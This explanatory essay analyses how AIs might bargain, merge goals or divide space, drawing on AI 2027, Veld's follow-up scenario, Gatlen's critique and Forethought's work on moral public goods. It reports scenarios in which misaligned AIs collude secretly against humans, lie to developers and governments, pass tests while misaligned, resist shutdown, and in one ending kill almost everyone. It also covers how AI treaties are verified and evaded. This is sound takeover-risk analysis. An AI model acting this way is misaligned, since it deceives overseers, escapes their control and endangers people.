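In both versions, the AIs commit in advance to how they will answer, and the user understands those commitments. Without this, the doctor would just hear each AI recommend its sponsor's drug. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that commitment fits today's models, which developers train once and then deploy, better than future agents that keep changing. They also assume that the user draws the right conclusions from what she hears, and that all users want the same thing.

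To test whether the condition is realistic, they had a model rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its ratings as the user's utility function. They made 100 imperfect copies by rewording the model's instructions. The best weighted average of the copies had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single copy. With real people's film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71 percent. A plain average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single copy. In opinion surveys, weighted combinations of nine models also matched individual Americans' answers better than any one model did.

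These are average errors, but the theorem as stated limits the largest error. A combination could match a person on nearly every question and still be badly wrong about one that matters a lot. Collina and colleagues measured the misalignment more directly in small simulated games with up to six AIs. In these games, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. Adding a second AI often helped considerably.

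Extra AIs help only if their errors differ. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping data. If advanced AIs all share a bias, no weighted average of their utilities will remove it. Averaging also fails for the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, since no mixture of paperclips and thumbtacks comes close to what humans want. It suits AIs that mostly share human goals but have different biases, which is a fairly optimistic view of misalignment.

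The doctor using the AIs also keeps control of the outcome, because they can influence her only by talking and she writes the prescription. After a multipolar transition, AIs might control factories and armies directly, and could make a deal without consulting any human.

The condition would still offer humans some protection in that case. If their utility is a weighted average of the AIs' utilities, any deal that makes every AI better off than it would be without one must also make humans better off. But if the alternative to a deal is a war that leaves humans with nothing, this guarantees them very little.

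## Consensus-1: two published scenarios of a deal between AIs

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes two AIs that secretly make a deal while humans think they control them. The AIs build a joint successor, an idea that may come from Scott Alexander, a co-author who also wrote the story of the paperclip and thumbtack AIs.

*AI 2027* is a forecast told as a story, with two endings. Its authors repeatedly asked what would happen next, threw out drafts that seemed implausible, and admit that much of it is guesswork. They endorse neither ending. Their organization, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

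### The race ending

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain competes with a Chinese one called DeepCent. OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. In the race ending, the company keeps going despite the warning signs, and Agent-4 builds a more capable model, Agent-5, whose only purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computers and advises the government. Only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands what is happening, because it would do the same if it could.

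The two AIs want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both AIs get factories and robots. In 2029 they propose ending the arms race they helped create by replacing both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want America, China and everyone else to flourish.

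Consensus-1 is a real compromise, but only between the goals of the two AIs. The American AI, Agent-5, exists to serve Agent-4, so its side of the compromise reflects Agent-4's goals, which are roughly to do impressive research, gain knowledge and resources, and increase the power of its own copies. The Chinese AI's goals are also represented, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe them because the details didn't seem important. They also don't say how much weight each AI's goals get.

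The weights on their values might not matter much for these two AIs. A laboratory or a power station probably has some value to both Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart, whereas a paperclip is worthless to an AI that wants thumbtacks. If the successor favored one of them too much, the other would still get a good part of what it wanted.

Consensus-1 gives humans no weight, but it waits to act against them because it cares more about winning reliably than winning soon. Meanwhile, people enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, and most conclude that the alignment problem has been solved. By mid-2030, humans are in the way of its factories, so it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

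Something faintly human survives in the form of creatures engineered to resemble people. They sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Those drives presumably come from training that rewarded the AI when humans approved of its work.

### Replacing the chips in stages

Wei Dai proposed that AIs build a joint successor, but he left open how two rivals could hand over their factories and weapons without one holding back. *AI 2027* gives a fairly detailed answer. The AIs design Consensus-1 and the hardware it runs on together, and each country gradually replaces its old chips with the new ones while the other watches.

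Suppose that each side starts with 100 units of computing power, and that computing power is a fair measure of strength. If one side breaks the deal after each has replaced 30 units, it has only its 70 old units to fight with. The 30 new units on its territory will enforce the treaty, so they join the other side's 100 units against it. It would be fighting with 70 units against 130, when it could have fought with 100 against 100 before the replacement began. A side that wants a war would therefore do better to start one before any units are replaced, and each further replacement makes breaking the deal less attractive.

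Either side could hide a few data centers full of old chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this to be very risky, because a country whose infrastructure mostly runs the new AI would hunt down its own hidden data centers.

The numbers are less reassuring when the sides are unequal. If one side starts with 500 units and the other with 100, the stronger side is still ahead, 350 to 250, after both have replaced 30 percent. The two forces are level only once the stronger side has replaced 40 percent. The weaker side might reasonably ask the stronger one to go first, or to start with its most important chips.

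All of this assumes that the new chips serve the treaty. If one AI hid a loyalty to itself in Consensus-1, every replacement would make that AI stronger, and its rival would be installing hostile chips in its own data centers. So gradual replacement deals with the handover but makes it even more important to check the successor's goal. *AI 2027* treats this as the easy part once the AIs know how to align a superintelligence, because if they can make one follow a written specification, they can make one follow a treaty.

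### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down, and build a series of more transparent models. One of these, Safer-4, is superintelligent and aligned with the committee. China's DeepCent-2 is misaligned, but tests indicate that it is aligned, and the Chinese government believes them.

In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China. It wants to work on interesting research tasks forever and gather resources in space, and it doesn't much care what happens on Earth. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, the AIs agree that Safer-4 will own most of space and DeepCent-2 will own the rest. If Safer-4 wants to replace the Chinese government, it must give DeepCent-2 a few extra percent.

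Consensus-1 also appears in this ending, but here its overriding goal is to enforce the treaty, and the new chips can't run anything else. There are two treaties, an attractive public peace agreement and a secret one, and the same machinery enforces both. Safer-4 reports everything to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace agreement.

The White House could try to warn the Chinese, perhaps using an AI lie detector to show that it was telling the truth. But the Chinese wouldn't trust a lie detector built by American AIs, and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged any built in China. Around 2030, China's AI systems help bring down its government, and countries join a federation that the United States controls.

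People then settle the solar system. The values they take with them depend on a second bargain, among the humans on the oversight committee. The members wonder whether their AI should balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans, all Americans, or a weighted compromise in which each committee member counts equally. They mostly try to avoid the question.

### Half of space for an AI that would probably lose

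The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two of the assumptions. OpenBrain now has strong American competitors, and Agent-4 resists when humans try to shut it down. Steven Veld wrote it as a fellow of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

Agent-4 expects its developers to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's AI, also misaligned, accepts the copy as a partner. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs work together throughout the company. They keep their separate goals, and neither betrays the other because neither could seize power alone. DeepCent's AI learns a great deal from Agent-4 and becomes Deep-2. Agent-4 later spreads itself across the internet, and over a dozen governments start to use it.

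The other side is Elara-3, an aligned AI that works for the United States and has just recovered the lead. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have drones, missiles and biological weapons, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. They could wait and gather more resources, but Elara-3 is improving faster than they are. In December 2027 they tell Elara-3 they would prefer a deal to war.

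The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 percent of space and Agent-4 25 percent. Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies, and can do as it likes with Earth. Consensus-1 will enforce the agreement, which is again hidden behind a public arms control treaty.

The handover is much more disruptive than in *AI 2027*. Making enough of the new chips takes almost a year. Until then, governments enforce the treaty more crudely, by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cutting the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips. Inspectors search for hidden data centers and laboratories. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. Even then, the AIs are only fairly sure that it will honor the secret agreement, because alignment is difficult for them too.

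The deal is honored. Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave to pursue their own alien projects, and humans settle the remaining galaxies, a quarter of what they might have had.

A reader asked why the two AIs would reveal weapons they had worked hard to hide. Veld replied, in the discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, that the AIs planned to attack immediately if there was no deal, so revealing the weapons would give Elara-3 little time to prepare. He thought other countries would sign a treaty they found suspicious because they would have few alternatives and every superhumanly persuasive AI in the world would be urging them to sign.

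Veld took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so its return may not show that deals between AIs naturally end this way. He tried two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected many nations' interests, and ran into problems with both. He isn't sure whether he was short of imagination or had found something interesting about the world. One reason he chose a story in which the deal holds is that a world war is harder to model. Kokotajlo thought the events were a bit too fast and too optimistic, and that the United States might have kept racing and won everything. He still took them seriously, because similar things often happen when his group plays out such crises as a game.

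### Blending the goals or dividing the resources

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Veld's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to the deal | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Elara-3, Deep-2 and Agent-4 |
| Aligned party | None | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |
| What Consensus-1 does | Pursues a blend of both AIs' goals | Enforces a division of space | Enforces a division of space |
| Human side's share of space | None | Most of it | 25 percent |
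| Humans | Almost all dead in 2030 | Settle space | Settle space |

Only the race ending contains a merged successor in Dai's sense. In the other two stories, Consensus-1 is closer to Bostrom's enforcement agency, and the parties continue to exist, each pursuing its own goals within its own territory.

A division is easier to specify than a blend. To blend two AIs' goals, someone has to find those goals, put them in common units and copy them into a new mind. To enforce a division, someone only needs to know where the borders are and whether anyone has crossed them. The parties can also write any split they like into the treaty, whereas a weighted sum can't reliably produce a 60–40 or 50–25–25 division of uniform matter, as the paperclip and thumbtack example showed.

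But a division can waste resources, as it did when the paperclip and thumbtack AIs split each type of matter 60–40. The AIs in Veld's scenario avoid the most obvious waste by giving Earth to the side that cares about it. They could avoid more by trading later, if the treaty allows it.

Consensus-1 also has to keep enforcing the border for as long as anyone wants one. Agent-4 will still be around in a billion years, probably much more capable, and with the same reasons to want Deep-2's half of space. Consensus-1 must stay strong enough to stop it, which would be unnecessary after a true merger because Agent-4 would no longer exist as a separate AI.

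In the race ending, neither AI wants humans alive, so they would have died even if the two AIs had divided the solar system instead of blending their values. Humans survive in the other stories because an AI that cares about them is a party to the deal. The table therefore doesn't show that humans should hope for a division rather than a blend. Consensus-1 protects the property of whoever negotiated the treaty. The Chinese government loses everything in every version, even though its AI takes part in the negotiations, because that AI isn't really working for it.

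### Why the stronger side settles for a quarter

Veld acknowledges that Agent-4 and Deep-2 ask for more than their strength would justify. He explains that they get it because Elara-3 wants to avoid the death and destruction of a war and is risk-averse, like the humans it represents. It would rather have a small slice of the universe for certain than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to risk-neutral. They expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, and the prize of whole galaxies is so large that they will accept a high risk of destruction to get it.

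The scenario contains no calculation, but a simple illustration can test whether these reasons could produce such a lopsided result. Only the 10 percent chance of takeover comes from the scenario, and the other numbers are invented. In the illustration, Agent-4 and Deep-2 act as one bloc with linear values, and all of space is worth 1 to each side. Without a deal, the bloc expects 0.1 and the human side expects 0.644. The human figure might represent a 90 percent chance of defeating the bloc, followed by life in a damaged world worth about 0.72.

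If the human side's utility is also linear, the frontier is a straight line, and the Nash solution gives humans (1 + 0.644 − 0.1)/2, or about 77 percent of space.

Now suppose instead that its utility is its share of space raised to the power 0.1. This is an extreme form of risk aversion. A thousandth of space is already worth half as much as all of it, and a quarter is worth 0.87. If s is the human side's share, the Nash solution maximizes

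(s^0.1 − 0.644) × (1 − s − 0.1).

The product is largest when s is about 0.25. So with the same disagreement point, changing the shape of one side's utility function reduces its share from 77 percent to 25 percent.

If risk-averse humans were offered 77 percent, giving up one percentage point would reduce their gain from the deal by only about 0.4 percent but increase the bloc's gain by almost 8 percent. The product therefore rises as they give up more, until their share falls to 25 percent. At that share, giving up another percentage point would reduce their gain by 1.5 percent and increase the bloc's by the same percentage.

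The same thing happens in Rubinstein's model of haggling, where each refusal risks ending the talks. Suppose the human side can accept 50 percent of space now or hold out for 60. The extra 10 percent is worth so little to it that holding out makes sense only if the risk of ending the talks is below 6 percent. The bloc, choosing between 40 percent now and 50 percent later, would accept a risk of up to 25 percent, so it can bargain harder.

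This doesn't show that 25 percent is the right forecast, because the figure of 0.644 was chosen to produce it. If the human side had a 90 percent chance of keeping everything and the war did no damage, its disagreement value would be 0.9. It would then refuse a quarter of space, which is worth only 0.87 to it, and the Nash solution would give it about 59 percent. Risk aversion alone would therefore make humans give up a large share of space, but less than three-quarters, so Veld needs both of his reasons to reach 25 percent.

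Holding 0.644 fixed also overstates the bloc's prospects against a human side with linear values. Such a side would give little weight to the destruction of one planet compared with billions of galaxies, so its disagreement value and its share would both be close to 0.9.

Satiable values have a similar effect to risk aversion. If the human side could get everything it wanted from a tenth of space, the Nash solution would give it exactly a tenth, and it would not consider this a loss. Many people may be a little like this, since they care far more about Earth and their families than about other galaxies. But a minority who wanted to fill the universe with flourishing lives would consider the same deal a catastrophe, and Elara-3 has to negotiate for both groups.

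Two other details of the scenario fit bargaining theory less well. First, it treats Agent-4 and Deep-2 as a single bloc, which favors humans. If each AI had its own veto, maximizing the product of all three gains would reduce the human share to about 16 percent. Second, Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which resembles Alexander's rule of sharing in proportion to strength. If neither AI has good prospects without the other, the Nash solution would divide their 75 percent about equally.

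### Whether a weaker AI can check the work

Gatlen, in a response to *AI 2027*, accepts that the two AIs have a reason to cooperate but doubts that they could. The most serious doubt is whether DeepCent's AI could verify what Agent-5 builds. If Agent-5 is much more capable, it could build a successor that secretly serves only Agent-5, and DeepCent's AI might never notice. DeepCent's AI would have to demand better terms to make up for that risk, perhaps better than Agent-5 would accept.

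Gatlen gives Agent-5 a 40 percent chance of winning a fight and DeepCent's AI a 10 percent chance, with a 50 percent chance that both are destroyed. With linear values, DeepCent's AI will accept any deal with an expected share above 10 percent. If it thinks there is an even chance that the successor is honest, it needs a promised share of at least 20 percent. Agent-5 can promise up to 60 percent, because it would expect only 40 percent from a fight. By these figures, a deal is possible as long as DeepCent's AI thinks the chance that the successor is honest is above one in six.

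That bar is quite low because the fight would be so destructive. But a better offer would do little to raise the weaker AI's confidence, because an Agent-5 that planned to cheat could promise 60 percent as easily as 20. Gatlen compares this to the lemon problem in economics, named after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about.

This objection applies most strongly to the race ending. Agent-5 is wildly superintelligent there, while DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman in early 2028, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain how DeepCent-2 checks the design. The gap is smaller in the slowdown ending. A few months before the deal, the American AI speeds up AI research 200-fold and the Chinese AI 150-fold. The three AIs in Veld's scenario are also fairly close in ability, and he allows them some doubt about the result. Agent-4 and Deep-2 can accept that doubt because they have only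 a 10 percent chance without a deal.

Humans are a far weaker party than any of these AIs. International inspectors can count the new chips, but they can't tell what Consensus-1 wants. Veld writes that world leaders can't extract credible commitments from AIs that are so much more intelligent than they are. Gatlen's objection may therefore be better at explaining why humans get cheated than at showing that the AIs' own deal would fail.

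Gatlen also doubts that the AIs could combine their values. A model's values are fused with the rest of its network, and Gatlen gives a 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own and transplant them accurately. Gatlen thinks it is hard even for one AI to build a successor it can trust, and gives Agent-4 only about a 7 percent chance of aligning Agent-5 well enough in the month the story allows. Agent-4 might therefore quietly stall the project rather than make itself obsolete. The longer the AIs take to build a joint successor, the more likely it is that humans become suspicious or that someone builds a better model.

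Gatlen makes clear that these percentages are intuitions, but Veld agrees with part of the argument. Replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, he wrote that one AI could not easily import another's abilities without the risk of importing its goals, because abilities and goals would be hard to tell apart inside the network. But in the race ending, the AIs have about a year between their first agreement and the treaty, and Agent-5 thinks about 200 times faster than a human. Whether that would be enough time is unknown.

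Dividing space mostly avoids this problem, because Agent-4 can keep its tangled values inside its own network and take them to its share of space. The AIs still have to align Consensus-1 with the treaty, and parts of the treaty will be difficult because it has to govern galaxies, but they can at least write its terms down.

### Deleting one AI by lot

Gatlen suggests something simpler, an idea credited to Alek Westover. Instead of fighting, the AIs draw lots, and the loser is deleted.

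| | Fight | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent's AI takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

Both AIs double their chances, and nobody has to extract values or design a new mind. The draw keeps the odds between them at four to one, as in a fight. DeepCent's AI could hold out for more. With linear values, the Nash solution would split the 50 percent saved by not fighting equally between them, making the odds 65 to 35.

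The attraction of deletion by lot depends heavily on those linear values. An AI with them doesn't care whether it gets a fifth of the universe or a one-in-five chance of all of it. The risk-averse human side in the earlier illustration would accept a guaranteed share of just over 1 percent rather than go to war, but it would refuse any draw that gave it less than a 64 percent chance of winning. Deletion by lot might therefore suit two misaligned AIs, but it would be a terrible way for humans to settle with either of them.

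The deal also has to be enforced against the loser, who would have nothing to lose by breaking it. Gatlen asks how each AI could be sure that the other had really been deleted, and how to ensure this without giving either AI the power to delete its rival before the draw. No stronger third party exists to oversee the process. Gatlen concludes that these trust problems may rule out any kind of cooperation.

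Replacing the chips gradually might help here. The two AIs could fill their data centers with new chips that run the draw and then load only the winner. They would still have to search for hidden copies of the loser, but they would be checking that the draw is fair and that a simple loading program works, instead of checking the mind of a superintelligence. Even a weaker AI could probably check the draw and the program.

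## A million owners of galaxies: what a merged successor would make

What a merged successor makes depends on the parties' weights and goals, especially on whether they value anything in common. With enough parties, even a weak shared interest can determine how nearly all the resources are used.

In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can use their galaxy to simulate copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or to create something everyone values, such as civilizations of happy, flourishing people. Everyone has linear values and cares 1,000 times as much about a galaxy of their own copies as about a galaxy of the shared good.

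If the owners act alone, each makes copies and gets a value of 1. If they all agree to make only the shared good instead of the copies they like best, each owner values the million galaxies at 0.001 apiece, for a total of 1,000.

The shared good is a moral public good. It is public because everyone who values it benefits, no matter who provides it, and moral because people care that it exists even if they never see or use it.

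### When the shared good wins

A successor with equal weights would also choose the shared good. A galaxy of one person's copies adds 1 to its total, while a galaxy of the shared good adds 0.001 for each of a million people, or 1,000. More generally, if all galaxies are alike and everyone's values are linear, the successor makes the shared good when

w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wn·sn > the largest of w1·p1, w2·p2, ..., wn·pn,

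where s is a party's value for a galaxy of the shared good and p is its value for a galaxy of its own private good.

Suppose only three AIs merge, with equal weights and the same ratio of 1,000 to 1. A galaxy of the shared good now adds 0.003 and a galaxy of any private good adds 1. The merged successor would make the shared good only if the AIs valued it more than a third as much as their private goods, so a merger of a few AIs would mostly make private goods. The three private goods would also tie, so the AIs would have to specify in the deal how to divide the galaxies among those goods.

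Even with a million parties, the merged successor might not make the shared good if one party is powerful. When the weights add up to 1 and everyone has the thousand-to-one ratio, the shared good scores 0.001 per galaxy and each private good scores its owner's weight. A party with 0.2 percent of the weight would therefore get the whole universe, so the others would refuse to sign. But a big owner wouldn't want the same deal as everyone else either. Someone with 5,000 of the million galaxies gets 5,000 from copies, but only 1,000 from a universe full of the shared good. He would contribute at most about 995 of his galaxies, even if everyone else contributed all of theirs.

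Forethought also works through an example with money. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and every good costs $1 a unit. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025·y + 0.000000000005·g,

where x is what they spend on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on copies of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. They value copies five billion times as much as the shared good.

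| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler with all the money | $400 | The rest | $0 |
| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The ruler buys basics until another dollar's worth would add less than 0.025 to utility, which happens at $400, and spends the rest on copies. People acting alone do the same with their $10,000 each. When they act together, an extra dollar from everyone puts $10 billion into the shared good, which adds 0.05 to each person's utility. That is more than a dollar spent on copies would add, and more than a dollar spent on basics would add after the first $100. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505. With fewer than five billion people, they would have kept buying copies.

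Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. These are guesses, and the number of parties a merger would need depends almost entirely on the actual ratio.

### Whether people care about the total

Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty "provided everyone else did". The AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrated it in *moral public goods* with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about his own. Giving a peasant a dollar is therefore worth only a cent to a noble. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble and gives it to the peasants, the result is worth $10 to each noble.

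One commenter doubted that people care about global poverty in this way. If they did, governments would presumably coordinate more on foreign aid, as they do on pollution and arms control. The commenter later admitted forgetting the World Bank. But perhaps people give mostly to be seen as good, even if only by themselves.

This doubt applies to the galaxy owners too. People who learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they had thought rarely give a larger share of their income. As Forethought acknowledges, they behave as though they had set aside a fixed share for good causes, whatever that share can achieve. Such a person cares about her own contribution rather than how much of the shared good exists, so joining a million others wouldn't change how she wanted to use her galaxy.

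### Goods that serve two goals at once

Parties that value different things can still gain from a bargain if one thing serves several of their goals. Suppose one galaxy owner cares only about pleasure and another only about freedom. They could fill both galaxies with societies that are very pleasant and very free. Forethought would call this a hybrid good. If these societies achieve 99.999 percent of what is possible on both views, each owner gets nearly two galaxies' worth of value instead of one.

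Two equal owners with linear values can therefore gain at most twofold. A hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal on a hundred different views, and Forethought doubts that such a thing usually exists.

A weighted sum handles hybrid goods well. Suppose a galaxy devoted to the hybrid gives the pleasure-lover 80 percent of the most they could get from it, and the freedom-lover 70 percent. With weights of one half each, the hybrid scores 0.75 and either pure good scores 0.5. The hybrid scores highest whenever the pleasure-lover's weight is between about 27 and 78 percent, so parties with quite unequal weights could still end up with the hybrid.

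But hybrids are hard to find when each party wants matter arranged in one exact way. An object that worked as both a paperclip and a thumbtack would help only if it used less metal than one of each and both AIs accepted the design.

Parties with similar values may find it especially hard to gain from trade. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who agree that worship is important but worship different gods, so no single act can serve both. Annie and Bob could each probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with each other.

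### Goals that don't compete

The gains can be much larger when the parties want different resources. Suppose most people would be happy with a fairly familiar utopia, while a small group wants to create as much well-being as possible. Forethought suggests that the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they want. If the minority had started with a thousandth of the galaxies, its gain would be almost a thousandfold, far above the ceiling for a hybrid good.

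They could also exploit other differences. Some groups might want resources soon, while others are happy to wait. A group that doesn't mind risk could trade a safe galaxy near home for a distant one that aliens may already have settled.

The Milky Way deal works because the majority's values are satiable. Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach. The majority scores 1 if it gets the Milky Way and 0 otherwise, and the minority scores the share of galaxies it gets. Giving up the Milky Way lowers the minority's score by a billionth of a point, so a successor will give it to the majority as long as the majority's weight is more than a billionth of the minority's. If the majority had linear values and wanted the same galaxies, such a tiny weight would get it nothing.

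### What slight concern for humans can buy

The same distinction matters for AIs that care slightly about humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay AIs' expansion into space by less than a month and require them to give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping humans only as digital minds might require giving up a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for humans might accept that loss.

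One commenter called this a fallacy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of her fruit budget on apples. A billionth of all resources might still be a whole galaxy, and an AI could do a lot with that.

The post's author replied that by caring slightly they meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that would buy. The author argued that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter thought this described some human behavior well but didn't fit AIs trained by reinforcement learning well.

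In terms of a merger, they disagree about whether an AI's concern for humans would be satiable or linear. If it is satiable, it could survive in the successor even with almost no weight. If it is linear, so that the AI weighs humans against whatever else it could make from the same matter, the successor will make those other things. The author expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25 percent.

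### Why linear values take most of the resources

Once a successor has met the satiable values, nearly all its resources remain for the linear ones. Likewise, in the example with money, everyone acting alone spends every dollar beyond the first $400 on copies. Forethought also expects people without linear values to trade away most of their resources, because they are less willing to give up a safe gain for a larger but riskier one.

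It gives two theoretical reasons why people might adopt linear values. First, on some theories of population ethics, the value of adding happy lives here can be independent of what happens in distant galaxies only if value is linear in the number of lives. Second, if the universe already contains far more good than anyone can affect, each person's contribution is too small for diminishing returns to show, so its value is approximately linear in its size.

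Linear values needn't be generous, though. Someone might want ever more shrines to their own image, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Billionaires have about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that much greater wealth wouldn't make people much more altruistic.

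The timing of a merger also matters. In a Nash bargain today, many people might get most of what they want from comfortable homes and long, healthy lives. Once they are rich enough to have those anyway, they have only their linear wants left to bargain over. People who sign early may therefore give away galaxies they would later want to keep.

### Several misaligned AIs

What misaligned AIs would build together depends on their goals, which nobody knows yet. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) sorted the possible goals of an AI that can do a human research engineer's work into kinds. He and two colleagues estimated how likely each kind was to feature prominently. The estimates add up to more than 100 percent because an AI can have several kinds of goal. The last column of the table is an inference from the examples above, not part of their forecast.

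| Kind of goal | Three estimates | Likely role in a merger |
|---|---|---|
| A distorted version of what developers wrote or intended | 70%, 40%, 50% | Partly shared, if the AIs had similar training |
| Things that helped in training, such as knowledge or power | 50%, 80%, 50% | Some shared, some private |
| Reward or high scores | 50%, 5%, 20% | Private, but possibly cheap to satisfy |
| Something else | 50%, 90%, 50% | Mostly private |

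If the AIs' goals are mostly unrelated, the successor will divide its matter among several goods that each matter to only one AI, apart from any hybrids it can find that serve more than one goal. A human would find little to value in such a universe.

Goals that helped the AIs in training might overlap more. Three AIs that value knowledge for its own sake could all value the same discovery, whoever makes it. If each valued knowledge more than a third as much as its private goals, a successor that gave their values equal weight would spend the universe's resources on research, like Consensus-1 in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Power is harder to share, because an AI that wants its own copies in charge gains nothing when a rival's copies are.

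An AI that wants reward might be much easier to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give such an AI nearly everything it wants that takes few resources to provide, such as a top score for each task, as long as they don't catch it undermining them. A successor could satisfy several reward-seekers at once and have almost all the galaxies left for any party with linear values. If no party had linear values, the successor might leave most of the universe alone, or it might use much of it to guard the scores.

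Modest wants don't make an AI safe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that such AIs may still disempower humans, once that becomes the most reliable way to secure what they want. Other misaligned AIs could also get their help by offering them little in return, which would make them useful allies for an AI that wants everything else.

AIs with distorted versions of similar instructions might share a faintly human value, such as a liking for approval. If they all liked the same kind of approval, the successor could end up mainly producing that. But if each wanted a slightly different kind of approving creature, they would be in the same position as Annie and Bob.

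The forecasters also thought an AI was at least 80 percent likely to have an if-else compromise, pursuing one goal in some situations and another in others. The successor would need to know which goal applies after a merger, a situation quite unlike the AI's training. Kokotajlo thinks an AI's goals may be stable only in fairly normal circumstances and hard to predict in strange ones. If so, even the AI might not know what it was asking the successor to make.

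Humans could survive this merger if just one of the AIs had a satiable wish to keep them alive, since the successor would inherit that wish. But it would just as readily inherit unpleasant wishes that take few resources to satisfy. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that an AI with a small interest in Earth might prefer to do something other than preserve it, such as filling it with rewarding work for a personal assistant.

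### Misaligned AIs with one aligned AI

An aligned AI would give human values their own weight in the merged utility function. The satiable part of those values would probably do very well, because misaligned AIs that don't care where their resources are would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth, or even the Milky Way, to humans.

The linear part would compete directly with the other AIs' goals. Unless there is a good hybrid, the aligned AI should insist on a fixed share, like the 25 percent of space that Elara-3 got in Veld's scenario, rather than rely on its weight in the merged utility function.

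It would then have to decide what to do with its share, putting it in much the same position as the galaxy owners. If it gave equal weight to eight billion people, even a weak common interest would outweigh any one person's private wishes, and most of its galaxies would go to something humans in general value.

Humans do better in the merger if they bargain as a group. Suppose humans together have 25 percent of the weight, but each person joins as a separate party. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the human shared good scores only 0.25 × 0.001 per galaxy. A misaligned AI with half the weight scores 0.5 for its own product, so it gets every galaxy. Humans would do better to let the aligned AI negotiate for a share of the galaxies first, then settle their own differences.

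### Many human groups with aligned AIs

A merger among many human groups most resembles the galaxy owners' deal and has the best chance of making something widely valued, but the result still depends on who the parties are. The oversight committee in *AI 2027* has ten members. If they merged just their own utility functions, with equal weights, the successor would make the shared good only if they valued it more than a tenth as much as their private goods.

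Nations might also prefer to make goods for their own people. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it makes copies of herself, 0.01 if it benefits her nation, and 0.0001 if it makes something that everyone values. Of the world's 10 billion people, 1 billion share her nationalism. If they all contribute one unit each to the national good, it is worth 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million to her, compared with 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million for the universal good if everyone in the world contributes.

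If the world consisted of ten such nations, a merger of all 10 billion people wouldn't change this. Each person would value a tenth of the universe devoted to her own nation's good ten times as much as a whole universe devoted to the universal good. The successor would therefore make national goods, and the nations would have to agree on how to divide the galaxies.

A shared good may also be worthless or even harmful. Forethought mentions that people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space as nature preserves. They might also favor societies of humanlike minds even if other kinds of minds could flourish more with the same resources. A weak preference can win if enough people share it, so Forethought suspects that what people have in common may matter more than how much they care about it.

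They may also have little in common. People today agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any goal. Forethought expects this agreement to weaken as technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. For example, a life designed for maximum pleasure might contain hardly any preferences, which would horrify someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying preferences.

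On the other hand, a minority could sometimes get a lot while everyone else gives up little. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and improving it takes few resources, the few who care more could bargain for it. A successor that used a weighted sum would improve that welfare without any bargaining. A majority vote might not, and it could even ban things that a minority values highly.

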